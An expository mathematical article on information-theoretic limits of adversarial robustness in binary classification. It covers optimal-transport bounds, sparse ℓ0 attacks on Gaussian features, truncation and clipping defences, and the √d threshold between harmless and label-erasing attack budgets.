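# How large an attack a classifier can tolerate without losing accuracy: information-theoretic limits of adversarial robustness

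## The question, and a general formula for the best achievable error

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong class. Researchers have constructed such examples against systems that recognise images, speech and malware. They have also proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have since broken most of them, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal recount in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019).

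A defence can fail because it is poor or because every classifier must fail on that problem against that adversary. To distinguish these cases, one branch of the theory looks for the lowest error that any classifier could achieve after an adversary of a given strength has altered the inputs. This limit is information-theoretic because it depends on how much information the altered inputs still contain about the true classes. More computing power or training data cannot lower it.

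Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, ask how much an adversary can change each input while the best classifier still matches the error it would have with no adversary, and how that threshold grows with the number of input features, d. The growth rate matters because real inputs are large (a small photograph has thousands of features), and a limit worked out for ten features is of little use unless we know how it scales. For the sparse attacks they study, the threshold is near √d.

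### The classifier, the adversary and the budget

Each input is a vector x of d numbers, called features, and has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A classifier C is any measurable function from inputs to labels, where measurability ensures that its errors have well-defined probabilities. It can be arbitrarily complex, and its designer may know the distribution of both classes exactly. These assumptions favor the defender, since a trained network has to infer the distributions from examples and can at best match the limits that follow.

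The adversary moves after the classifier is fixed, knowing the classifier, the input x and its true label. He replaces x with an altered input x′, and the classifier receives only x′. Because he knows the label, he can push the two classes towards each other, which random noise would not do.

A budget caps the size of the change x′ − x, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose an input has four features and the adversary changes them by 3, 0, 0 and 4. The ℓ0 size of this change is 2, the number of features changed. The ℓ2 size is 5, the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is 4, the largest single change. An ℓ0 budget of k lets the adversary replace the values of any k features with any others, which is a reasonable model of swapping a few words in a text. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the adversary change every feature, but only slightly. Below, ε stands for any of these budgets when the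 kind doesn't matter.

Two error rates follow from this set-up:

standard error of C = P( C(x) ≠ y )

robust error of C at budget ε = P( C(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x )

The words "for some x′" mean that the adversary will find an alteration that fools the classifier whenever a permitted one exists. The lowest standard error over all classifiers is the optimal standard error, also known as the Bayes error, and the lowest robust error over all classifiers is the optimal robust error, L\*(ε). The optimal standard error is therefore L\*(0). The tolerated budget is the largest budget at which L\*(ε) still equals L\*(0). The label-erasing budget is the smallest one at which L\*(ε) reaches 1/2, so that a coin toss does as well as any classifier. Sometimes the two budgets grow at the same rate in d, and the attack goes abruptly from harmless to making classification no better than chance.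 In other cases there is a wide range of budgets between them at which the attack does partial damage. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, found examples of both.

Under this definition, the altered input keeps the label of the original, even if a reasonable person would now label it differently. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, compare this with a definition that judges the classifier by the true label at x′. Under that alternative, a classifier that always outputs the true label has zero robust error at every budget, so there is no threshold to find. The definition used here is the right one while budgets are too small to change what an input is. At large budgets, an error of 1/2 may mean only that the adversary is allowed to turn an image of a cat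 into an image of a dog.

### What it means to lose no accuracy

"Without losing accuracy" has at least three readings, and they can give very different answers for the same problem.

*Exact tolerance* means that L\*(ε) = L\*(0) at a fixed dimension. *Asymptotic tolerance* means that L\*(ε) − L\*(0) goes to zero as the number of features d grows, with a budget that may grow with d, though the difference may be positive at every finite d. Delgosha and colleagues prove their threshold in this sense. *Constant-factor tolerance* requires only that L\*(ε) stay below a fixed multiple of L\*(0). If the best classifier already errs on 15.9% of unaltered inputs, a coin toss errs only 3.15 times as often, so any budget meets the requirement with a factor of 3.2. Constant-factor tolerance is therefore meaningful only when the standard error goes to zero as d grows.

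Exact tolerance has a convenient consequence. An unaltered input lies within every budget, so a classifier's robust error is never lower than its standard error. Suppose that L\*(ε) = L\*(0), and let C be a classifier that attains the optimal robust error. Then

L\*(0) ≤ standard error of C ≤ robust error of C = L\*(ε) = L\*(0),

and every inequality has to be an equality. So C is also the best possible classifier when no adversary is present. Its designer does not have to choose between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness on altered ones. The asymptotic version runs the same way, with a sequence of classifiers whose two errors both approach L\*(0).

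This guarantee no longer holds above the tolerated budget. Bhagoji and colleagues found that, for some normally distributed data, the most robust classifier changes with the budget, so a classifier designed for a strong adversary is less accurate when there is no attack. However, exceeding the tolerated budget does not always create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A later example has no such trade-off, even though its error rises with every increase in the budget.

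### How far two classes overlap

The optimal standard error depends only on the total variation distance between the two classes. If P is the distribution of inputs with label −1 and Q is the distribution of inputs with label +1, their total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference P(A) − Q(A) over all events A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

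To see the connection, take a classifier that answers −1 when the input falls in A and +1 otherwise. It is correct with probability ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)), so its error is ½(1 − [P(A) − Q(A)]). The best choice of A makes the bracket as large as possible, and therefore

L\*(0) = ½(1 − TV(P, Q)).

The rest of the argument uses a small example. Each input has one feature, its position on a line, and only three positions occur in the unaltered data. Ten typical inputs from each class have the following positions.

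| Position | Class −1 | Class +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |

The event "position at most 2" has probability 0.8 in class −1 and 0.4 in class +1. No event has a larger difference between the two probabilities, so the total variation distance is 0.4. The optimal standard error is 0.3. A classifier that answers −1 below position 6 and +1 from there on achieves this error, since it misclassifies two of the ten inputs in class −1 and four of the ten in class +1.

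The same distance has a second description, which is the useful one against an adversary. A coupling of P and Q is a way to draw two inputs together, one from each class, so that each taken alone has the right distribution. The draws may depend on each other in any way. If they are independent, the two positions in the example agree with probability 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.26. Deliberate pairing gives much more agreement. With ten inputs from each class, we can pair one from each class at position 0, three at position 2 and two at position 10, so that six of the ten pairs agree. The four remaining inputs of class −1 are at position 0 and the four of class +1 are at position 10, so these pairs disagree. No pairing gets more than six agreements. A coupling that makes the two draws equal as often as possible is called a maximal coupling, and under it they differ with probability exactly TV(P,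 Q), here 0.4. Total variation is therefore both the largest gap over events and the smallest probability of disagreement over couplings.

### The pairing argument

An adversary can force errors if he can make inputs from different classes identical. Take one input from each class and suppose that some point z lies within the adversary's budget of both. He can submit z in place of either input. The classifier gives z one label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. Bhagoji and colleagues call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable.

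Now draw pairs from any coupling of the two classes. In each pair that can meet, the classifier is open to attack on at least one member. The probability that it fails on the class −1 draw plus the probability that it fails on the class +1 draw is therefore at least the probability that the pair can meet. The robust error is half of that sum, because each label has probability 1/2. It depends only on how each class is distributed and not at all on how the draws are paired, so the bound holds for every coupling and one may pick the coupling that makes it strongest:

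L\*(ε) ≥ ½ × (largest probability, over couplings, that the pair can meet).

Equivalently, L\*(ε) ≥ ½(1 − D(ε)), where D(ε) is the smallest probability, over couplings, that the pair cannot meet. At ε = 0, two inputs meet only if they are equal, so D(0) is the total variation distance and the bound reduces to the formula for the optimal standard error. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, two inputs can meet exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, since the attack can move each one halfway. Under a sparse attack, they can meet exactly when they differ in at most 2k features.

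In the example, the six pairs that agree can meet at any budget. While ε is below 4, inputs at position 10 cannot meet inputs at other positions, and no re-pairing raises the count above six. At ε = 4, inputs at positions 2 and 10 can meet at position 6. We can then split the three pairs that agreed at position 2, and pair their class −1 members with class +1 inputs at position 10 and their class +1 members with class −1 inputs at position 0. This allows nine of the ten pairs to meet. At ε = 5, all ten can meet.

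| Budget | Pairs that can meet, out of ten | D(ε) | Lower bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 4 up to just below 5 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Why the bound is exact

A coupling gives a lower bound on the error, and the best such bound equals the lowest achievable error. For finitely many inputs, this follows from a classical theorem about graphs.

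We can draw a graph with a dot for each of the ten inputs in each class, and a line between two dots of opposite classes whenever the adversary can make them meet. A matching in this graph is a set of pairs joined by lines, with no input used twice. The inputs on which the adversary can make a given classifier fail form a vertex cover, a set that contains at least one end of every line. Conversely, any vertex cover yields a classifier that fails only on inputs in the cover. No two inputs of opposite classes outside the cover can meet, so the regions the adversary can reach from the remaining −1 inputs and from the remaining +1 inputs do not overlap, and the classifier can answer −1 throughout the first region and +1 everywhere else. The fewest failures any classifier can have is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which equals the size of the largest matching by the König–Egerváry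 theorem. At ε = 4 the largest matching has nine pairs, and the classifier with its boundary at position 5 has nine failures among the twenty inputs, an error of 0.45.

For continuous distributions the same duality belongs to the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here the cost is 1 for a pair that cannot meet and 0 for a pair that can, and D(ε) is the lowest total cost. Pydi and Jog rely on a theorem of Strassen, by which D(ε) also equals the largest value of Q(A) − P(A²ᵋ) over closed sets A, where A²ᵋ contains every point within 2ε of A. From such a set one can read off a classifier: answer +1 within ε of A and −1 elsewhere. An input of class +1 in A is safe, because the adversary cannot move it out of the region labelled +1. An input of class −1 is in danger only if it starts within 2ε of A. The robust error is therefore at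 most ½(1 − [Q(A) − P(A²ᵋ)]), and with the best A this comes down to the lower bound. Hence

L\*(ε) = ½(1 − D(ε)).

Published proofs of the equality assume conditions of differing generality. Bhagoji and colleagues prove it for complete and separable spaces, such as ordinary d-dimensional space. They require the set of points that the adversary can reach from x to be non-empty and closed, and not to jump outwards when x moves slightly (upper hemicontinuity). They also prove that some classifier attains the optimum, which the trade-off argument above assumed. Pydi and Jog consider adversaries with a distance budget and classifiers whose +1 region is closed.

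Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, allows any attack defined by a closed set of permitted alterations, including attacks that erase pixels, whether or not the set is based on a distance. His lower bound counts a pair only if the adversary can turn one member into the other. For a distance budget, that means a gap of at most ε where Pydi and Jog allow 2ε, so the bound is valid but can be too low. For the 2ε formula to equal the true optimum, the space needs the midpoint property, which means that any two points have a third point halfway between them. In the three-position example, suppose that the system rejects every input except 0, 2 and 10. At a budget of 5, the positions 0 and 10 are within 2ε of each other, and the distance formula gives an error of 1/2. But the adversary cannot move 0 and 10, or 2 and 10, to a common accepted input,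 so the true optimum is still 0.3. The formula remains correct if it counts pairs that the adversary can move to a common input instead of pairs within 2ε.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that robust error can be undefined, because the set of inputs within ε of a Borel measurable region may not itself be Borel measurable. They report that overlooking this problem has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work. In d-dimensional space, using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets avoids the problem, and none of the thresholds in the literature discussed here depend on it.

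The same paper extends the formula to classes of unequal probability, where part of the more common class is left unpaired. It also restates the formula in a way that makes calculations easier. Suppose the adversary can replace each class's distribution with any other that he can reach by moving every input at most ε. The optimal robust error is then the Bayes error for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. With more than two classes, the formula uses groups drawn from several classes instead of pairs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers penalties other than a count of errors, such as the cross-entropy used to train networks.

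### Testing a budget

L\*(ε) and L\*(0) come from the same formula, so they are equal exactly when D(ε) = TV(P, Q). A budget ε is therefore tolerated, in the exact sense, if the smallest probability that the adversary cannot move both inputs in a pair to the same point is no lower than the smallest probability that the two inputs differ. This means that moving inputs does not let the adversary match more of the two classes than already overlaps.

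In the three-position example, a good classifier can tolerate every budget below 4 without losing accuracy. Once ε reaches 1, the adversary can bring inputs at 0 and 2 together, but this causes no extra errors because the classifier gives both positions the same label. Its boundary can lie in the stretch between 2 and 10, where neither class has any inputs. In general, for distance budgets, exact tolerance requires an empty corridor of width 2ε along the boundary of some optimal classifier. If the classes do not overlap, the corridor is the gap between them, and the robust error can be zero only if that gap is at least 2ε wide, as Pydi and Jog note.

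Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so wherever the decision boundary lies, some correctly labelled inputs are within ε of it, and the adversary can push them across. A classifier for such data therefore cannot exactly tolerate any positive distance budget or, by the same reasoning, a sparse budget of even one feature. All positive results about normal data therefore use the asymptotic sense, which allows inputs near the boundary as long as the probability of a successful attack tends to zero as d grows.

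The simplest case with numbers has one feature, which follows N(1, 1) in class +1 and N(−1, 1) in class −1, and a budget of ε = 0.2. With no adversary the best classifier answers with the sign of x. It errs on an input of class +1 if the noise is below −1, and symmetrically for the other class, so L\*(0) = Φ̄(1), about 0.159. (Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.)

With the adversary present, the same classifier fails on an input of class +1 whenever x is below 0.2, which happens if the noise is below −0.8. Its robust error is Φ̄(0.8), about 0.212. To show that no other rule does better, one needs a coupling under which the pair can meet with probability 0.424, twice that error. Such a coupling exists if the adversary shifts all inputs of class +1 down by 0.2 and all inputs of class −1 up by 0.2. The altered classes follow N(0.8, 1) and N(−0.8, 1), whose total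 variation distance is 0.576, so a maximal coupling makes the altered inputs coincide with probability 0.424. The resulting lower bound equals the classifier's robust error, so L\*(0.2) = Φ̄(0.8). The more obvious coupling, which subtracts 2 from each input of class +1 to obtain its partner in class −1, gives no useful bound because the members of every pair are 2 apart and cannot meet at a budget of 0.2.

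| | No adversary | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability that a pair cannot meet | 0.683 | 0.576 |
| Optimal error | 0.159 | 0.212 |

The attack budget does not pass the test, and errors rise by a third. Dohmatob's version of the bound, which compares distances with ε, would give only Φ̄(0.9), about 0.184.

Pydi and Jog prove the general statement for this problem. The optimal robust error is Φ̄(1 − ε) for ε below 1, and 1/2 from ε = 1 onwards. Up to ε = 1, the sign of x is the best rule both with and without the adversary, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but any positive budget still raises the optimal error. Beyond ε = 1, the sign rule's robust error exceeds 1/2, reaching 0.69 at ε = 1.5, and a classifier that ignores its input does better.

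They also give a test for the label-erasing budget. The error is 1/2 if and only if some coupling places the two members of a pair within 2ε of each other with probability 1. The smallest distance for which such a coupling exists is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes, and the label-erasing budget is half of it. For the two normal classes this distance is 2, attained by the coupling that failed above, which subtracts 2 from everything. More familiar transport distances, which average over pairs, yield bounds that are easier to compute but often too loose to use. In this example the averaged bounds give no information until ε exceeds 1, but the error already reaches 1/2 at ε = 1.

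### Why the standard error stays fixed as features are added

In principle, the formula gives the best achievable error for any single problem, although the best coupling may be very hard to find when there are thousands of features. For finite image datasets, a computer can search for it. To say how a threshold scales with the dimension d, one also has to decide which problems at different dimensions count as comparable.

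Suppose d independent features are each distributed as N(yμ, 1). The best classifier adds them up, and its error is Φ̄(μ√d). If μ stays at 0.1 as d grows, the error is 0.159 at d = 100, 0.023 at d = 400 and less than one in a million at d = 2,500. An adversary who may overwrite ten features therefore faces a quite different task at each d. If the best classifier withstands more overwriting at d = 2,500, the reason might be the high dimension itself, or merely that the features together give overwhelming evidence of the label. If μ instead shrinks faster than 1/√d, the error approaches 1/2, the error of random guessing, which the adversary cannot make worse.

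Delgosha and colleagues therefore set μ = c/√d for a constant c, so that every feature becomes slightly weaker as more are added. With this noise the error is Φ̄(c) at every dimension. Their earlier paper considers normal classes with mean yμ, where μ is now a vector, and any covariance matrix Σ. There they fix the baseline by scaling the problem so that Σ^(−1/2)μ, the mean μ in units of the noise, has length 1. The optimal standard error is then Φ̄(1), about 0.159.

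The convention describes inputs whose evidence spreads more thinly as the number of features grows, so a threshold derived under it may not hold for data in which a few features stay informative however many others are added. The convention also matters more for some budgets than for others. A sparse budget limits how many features can change, and that number is the same in metres or millimetres, so the data can be rescaled freely. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can be interpreted only relative to the size of the noise, which is why the worked example gave both classes a standard deviation of 1.

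## Many equally weak Gaussian features under a sparse attack

The simplest problem that follows this convention has d independent, equally informative features. Given the label y, each feature is Gaussian with mean y/√d and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000, the mean is 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, so the sign of a single feature matches the label only 50.4% of the time.

The features are much more informative together. The score S = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d follows N(y, 1) for every d, and predicting y by the sign of S attains the optimal standard error of Φ̄(1), about 0.159. Delgosha et al. (2021) use this problem as a running example.

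### Why a weighted sum fails

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, perhaps adds a constant, and answers with the sign of the result. Suppose that the seventh feature has a non-zero weight. The adversary can replace x₇ with a number so large that its term outweighs everything else in the sum, and by choosing the sign of that number he chooses the answer. This works on every input, so the robust error is 1 as soon as k = 1. The only linear rule that escapes gives every feature a weight of zero, and it errs half the time because it ignores its input. (Delgosha and colleagues put the robust error of every linear classifier at 1/2, but under their own definition that figure is right only for a rule that ignores its input.)

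An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget rules out this attack because it limits how far any single feature can move. Linear rules are often the most robust under these budgets. Under a sparse budget, the classifier itself has to limit how much any one feature can contribute.

### Truncation

Truncation is one way to limit the effect of a sparse attack. The classifier discards the k largest and k smallest of the d values it receives, adds up the rest and answers with the sign of the total. Suppose an input of class +1 has five features, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.8, which add up to 0.8. If the adversary replaces 1.1 with −1,000, the ordinary sum falls to −1,000.3. With k = 1, truncation discards −1,000 and 0.4, and the rest add up to −0.7. The answer is still wrong, but the total is only 1.5 below the original sum. With thousands of features, a shift of that size hardly matters, because the sum is typically about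 √d in magnitude.

Delgosha and colleagues prove that if the adversary alters at most k features, and k is less than d/2, then the truncated sum of the altered input differs from the ordinary sum of the original input by at most 8kM. Here M is the largest absolute value among the original features.

Their proof starts from the fact that every value left after truncation lies between −M and M. Only altered features can exceed M, and there are at most k of them, so they all fall among the k largest values, which truncation discards. The same goes for values below −M.

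The attack changes the truncated sum by at most 6kM. At most 2k features survive truncation only before the attack, and at most 2k only after it, and each of these changes the sum by at most M. At most k features survive both times with an altered value, and each can change the sum by up to 2M by moving from one end of the range to the other. Truncating the original input also removes 2k terms from its ordinary sum, each of size at most M, which accounts for the remaining 2kM.

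The lemma bounds the truncated classifier's error. On an input of class +1, the classifier can fail only if some permitted alteration brings the truncated sum to zero or below. By the lemma, this requires x₁ + … + x_d ≤ 8kM or, after dividing by √d, S ≤ 8kM/√d.

It remains to control M. The largest of d normal variables grows very slowly with d, roughly as √(2 log d), where log is the natural logarithm. Delgosha and colleagues show that M exceeds 2√(2 log d) with probability at most 1/√(2 log d). Outside that event, the classifier fails only if S ≤ 16k√(2 log d)/√d. Since S follows N(1, 1), and class −1 is the mirror image, the optimal robust error satisfies

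L\*(k) ≤ 1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 log d)/√d).

If k is small compared with √(d/log d), the right-hand side tends to Φ̄(1) as d grows, so in the limit the attack does no damage. The full version of their classifier can also discard some features before it truncates, but when the features are equally strong, this bound is lowest if the classifier keeps them all. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues later built truncation into the first layer of neural networks.

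### An attack that erases the label

An adversary who can change enough features can give the altered inputs the same distribution in both classes. Delgosha and colleagues construct such an attack one feature at a time.

Suppose the label is +1. If a feature is zero or negative, the adversary leaves it alone, because it already points to the wrong class. If it has a positive value x, he divides its density at x under class −1 by its density there under class +1, which gives e^(−2x/√d). He keeps the feature with this probability and otherwise replaces it with a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. At d = 10,000, he keeps a feature of value 1 with probability 0.980 and a feature of value 3 with probability 0.942. When the label is −1, he does the same with the signs reversed.

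The features that he keeps now have the same density in both classes, namely the lower of the two original densities at each point. The share that he overwrites is also equal in both classes, and the new values come from the same uniform distribution. An altered feature therefore carries no information about the label. Since the features are independent, neither does the whole input, and no classifier can beat a coin toss. (The description of the attack in the paper swaps the probabilities of keeping and overwriting, and Delgosha and colleagues left this unchanged in a manuscript for the journal version. Their formula for the resulting density requires the order given here.)

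The attack overwrites a feature with a probability equal to the total variation distance between N(1/√d, 1) and N(−1/√d, 1), which is at most 0.798/√d. The expected number of changes is therefore at most 0.798√d. The actual number varies from input to input, though, and the adversary may never exceed his budget. Delgosha and colleagues give him a budget of √d·log d and have him leave the whole input unaltered whenever the attack would need more. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t, shows that this happens with probability at most 1/log d. Hence

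L\*(√d·log d) ≥ 1/2 − 1/log d.

### The transition at √d

In the limit of many features, these bounds establish an abrupt change in the optimal robust error. If the budget grows with the dimension as k = d^α, the error tends to 0.159, its value with no adversary, when α is below 1/2, and to 1/2 when α is above 1/2. Delgosha and colleagues (2022) prove the same transition for a broad family of other noise distributions.

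The two bounds differ by a factor of (log d)^1.5. The defence covers budgets that are small compared with √(d/log d), whereas the attack requires a budget of √d·log d, and the theorems do not determine the error in between. The factor grows more slowly than any positive power of d, but it is about 28 at d = 10,000.

The bounds are also very loose at realistic dimensions. With d = 10,000, √(2 log d) is 4.29, so the upper bound for a single altered feature is 0.233 + Φ̄(0.313) = 0.610. A classifier that ignores its input has an error of 1/2, so the theorem gives the defender no useful guarantee at this size. For k = 1, the bound first drops below 1/2 when d is a little over 30,000. Its term 1/√(2 log d) shrinks so slowly that it reaches 0.01 only when d has more than 2,000 digits. For an attacker who can alter √d·log d features, which is 921 when d = 10,000, the theorem gives an error of at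 least 0.391.

This looseness comes mostly from convenient steps in the proofs. The term 0.233, for example, is an upper bound on the probability that some feature has a size above 8.58, but at d = 10,000 the true probability is about one in ten trillion. Finding out what an attack on 10,000 features can do requires better constants.

### How many changes erase the label

The sharper constants below are a calculation made here from standard limit theorems, not a published theorem.

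The factor log d in the attack comes only from using Markov's inequality to bound the number of changes. Because the adversary decides whether to change each feature independently, the number of changes stays close to its mean, and a budget slightly above 0.798√d is enough when d is large. The published attack cuts both class densities down to their overlap and replaces the rest with noise. The adversary can halve the budget by instead moving both classes to the average of their two densities, which is half as far from each class as the classes are from each other.

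A simple way for the adversary to hide the label is to flip signs. When the label is +1, he replaces each positive feature value x with −x with probability ½(1 − e^(−2x/√d)). When the label is −1, he flips negative values in the same way, using |x| in the formula. Every feature then follows the average of the two class densities, whatever the label, and he changes about 0.399√d features.

The pairing argument gives the same number. If we draw one input from each class and use a maximal coupling for each feature, the two inputs differ in about 0.798√d features. Changing up to k features in each input can make them identical if 2k is at least that number, so k has to be at least about 0.399√d.

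At d = 10,000, the attack changes 40 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A budget of 60 changes is enough for all but about one input in a thousand, and at that budget every classifier has a robust error above 0.498. The published theorem needed a budget of 921 changes to reach a much weaker conclusion.

No attack can do substantially better, because a very crude classifier survives any smaller budget. Let each feature vote for +1 if it is positive and for −1 if it is negative, and let the majority decide. A feature votes correctly with probability 1/2 + 0.399/√d, so correct votes outnumber wrong ones by 0.798√d on average, with a standard deviation close to √d. An overwritten feature can at worst turn a correct vote into a wrong one, which reduces the lead by 2. The robust error of the vote therefore tends to

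Φ̄(0.798 − 2k/√d).

This is below 1/2 whenever k is below 0.399√d, the number of changes the sign-flipping attack needs. The label-erasing budget is therefore 0.399√d in the limit, with no logarithmic factor.

### How many changes do no damage

The majority vote is robust, but it ignores the magnitude of each feature, so a value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 3. With no adversary, its error is 0.212, compared with 0.159 for the best classifier. Clipping the features is a compromise. The classifier replaces any value above a threshold B with B and any value below −B with −B, then adds up the results. One altered feature can then move the sum by at most 2B. The classifier gives nearly the same answers as the majority vote when B is very small, and as the ordinary sum when B is very large.

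If k/√d tends to zero as d grows, however slowly, the defender can let B grow slowly enough that kB/√d also tends to zero, for instance by setting B to the square root of √d/k. The shift that the attack causes in the score S then tends to zero, as does the accuracy lost to clipping, so the robust error tends to 0.159. Asymptotically, a good classifier therefore tolerates every budget that is small compared with √d.

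It cannot tolerate a fixed multiple of √d, even a small one. To see this, let the adversary leave most features alone and flip only those that point to the true label with a size above B. He flips such a feature x with probability (|x| − B)/√d, which reduces the evidence in each large feature to that of a feature of size B. On average this takes

[φ(B) − B·Φ̄(B)]·√d

changes, where φ is the standard normal density. Against this attack, the error of the best classifier tends to Φ̄(s), where s² is the average of the smaller of z² and B² for a standard normal z. A classifier that clips at B has the same limiting error against every attack with that budget, so neither side can improve. With B = 1, for instance, the adversary needs 0.083√d changes and the error is 0.236. As s is below 1 for every finite B, any fixed multiple of √d costs some accuracy.

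The calculation also qualifies the 2022 finding by Delgosha and colleagues that there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy in this setting. The finding holds for budgets d^α with α above or below 1/2, but when the budget is a fixed multiple of √d, the most robust classifier depends on the multiple. The classifier that clips at B = 1 is optimal against 0.083√d changes, but its error on unaltered inputs is 0.171, slightly above the 0.159 for the ordinary sum. This trade-off does not appear in the theorem because budgets of 0.01√d and 0.3√d have the same exponent in the limit.

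The truncated sum can also be analysed exactly. The worst attack on it overwrites the k largest features with huge negative numbers. Truncation discards these numbers and the k largest of the remaining features, so the sum loses exactly its 2k largest original terms. In the five-feature example these were 1.1 and 0.4, which explains the shift of 1.5. The shift is therefore never more than 2kM, a quarter of the published limit. But the logarithmic factor remains because truncation removes the largest features. When k is near √d, their average size is about √(log d), so the truncated sum fails when k is any fixed multiple of √d, once d is large enough. Clipping avoids this loss because a large unaltered feature still counts, up to the level B.

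The robust errors below are normal approximations at d = 10,000. The truncated sum discards the k largest and k smallest values, and the clipping level is the best one for each k.

| Overwritten features | Truncated sum | Majority vote | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

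Truncation works well against one change, but with about 17 or more it is no better than a coin toss. The other two rules remain useful until nearly 40. Even so, an adversary who controls only 0.4% of the features can remove all information about the label, and one who controls 0.1% raises the error from 16% to about 25%.

### The same threshold in robust mean estimation

Long before adversarial examples, statisticians studied a version of this problem in which they had to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from a sample that someone had partly corrupted. Here the sample is the d features of one input, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the adversary has corrupted a fraction k/d of them. The classifier only has to decide which mean is the true one.

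*All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) reports that the best possible estimation error from n observations in p dimensions, when k of the observations are corrupt, is of order √(p/n) + k/n. Here the observations are the d features, each a single number, so p = 1, n = d, and the error is of order 1/√d + k/d. The term 1/√d is ordinary sampling error, present even without an adversary. The corruption term k/d reaches the same size when k is about √d, and corruption alone can then hide the difference between the two means. This is the same threshold as for classification.

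*Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) confirms that the corruption term is proportional to k/n when this fraction is small. For every fraction below one half, it finds that corruption contributes a squared error of order (k/n)²·log(e/(1 − 2k/n)) when the noise has variance 1. The logarithm matters only when nearly half the sample is corrupt. At k = √d, the fraction is 1/√d and the logarithm is close to 1.

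The majority vote is the sign of the sample median. Overwriting k values moves the median by at most about 2.51k/d, which equals the true mean 1/√d when k is 0.399√d. The vote is also a Scheffé estimate, which compares two candidate distributions by counting the observations that fall where one density is higher than the other. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015) uses such an estimate to decide between two distributions when part of the sample is corrupt.

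Truncation corresponds to removing suspicious observations and averaging the rest. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* states that this strategy may succeed in low dimension but fails in high dimension. Here the input's thousands of features serve as observations of a single number, so the high-dimensional failure doesn't apply.

Truncation falls short of clipping by a factor of order √(log d), and a similar gap appears in robust estimation. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) aims for an estimation error of order k/n in high dimension, where earlier fast algorithms had errors larger by a factor of √(log(n/k)). That factor is also of order √(log d) when n = d and k is near √d.

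The two problems differ in how much the adversary knows. In Huber's contamination model, which much of this literature uses, observations are corrupted at random, whereas the sparse adversary sees the whole input and chooses which features to change. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the best error rates under random and adversarial corruption differ by at most a logarithmic factor, according to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019). In the equal-feature problem, an adversary who must work with randomly chosen features needs about 0.798√d of them to erase the label. This is only twice as many as an adversary needs when he can choose them, because about half of the random features already point to the wrong class.

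### What happens when the features are stronger

The threshold is near √d only because the signal in each feature shrinks as 1/√d. Suppose instead that each feature follows N(ym, 1) for some small m. The total variation distance between the two versions of a feature is then about 0.798m, and the sign-flipping attack changes half that share of the features. Erasing the label therefore takes about

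0.4·m·d

changes. With m = 1/√d this is 0.4√d, as before. If m stays fixed while d grows, the label-erasing budget is a fixed fraction of the input.

If m = 0.1 and d = 10,000, each feature has ten times the signal it had before, and the adversary now needs about 400 changes, or 4% of the features. With 300 changes, the majority vote still errs on only 2.4% of inputs. But with no adversary, the best classifier's error is now Φ̄(10), which is less than 10⁻²², compared with 0.159 before. An error of 2.4% is more than 10²⁰ times larger than that, so the distinction between asymptotic and constant-factor tolerance matters here.

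Stronger features also make the transition more abrupt. With m = 1/√d, the error climbs gradually from 0.159 to 1/2 as k goes from 0 to 0.4√d. If m shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, then m√d grows without limit. The majority vote has a robust error close to Φ̄(0.798m√d − 2k/√d), which tends to zero if k is a fixed fraction, less than 1, of 0.4md. When k is slightly above 0.4md, the error of every classifier tends to 1/2. The change happens over a range of k of order √d, which is narrow compared with 0.4md.

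The formula 0.4md holds only while m is small. For any m, the exact share of features that the adversary must change is half the total variation distance between the two versions of a feature. This share is 34% at m = 1 and approaches 50% as m grows. It cannot exceed 50%, because the adversary can make two inputs identical by changing half the features of each, even if the inputs differ in every feature.

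## The same problem with other kinds of noise

The √d threshold also holds for some non-Gaussian noise. Delgosha and colleagues (2022) let each feature be x_i = yμ + z_i, where μ = c/√d for a constant c and the noise terms z_i are drawn independently from a density q that the classifier knows. Under four conditions on q, they prove that the optimal robust error tends to the same limit as the optimal standard error if the adversary can change at most d^(1/2−δ) features, for some fixed δ > 0, and tends to 1/2 if the adversary can change d^(1/2+δ).

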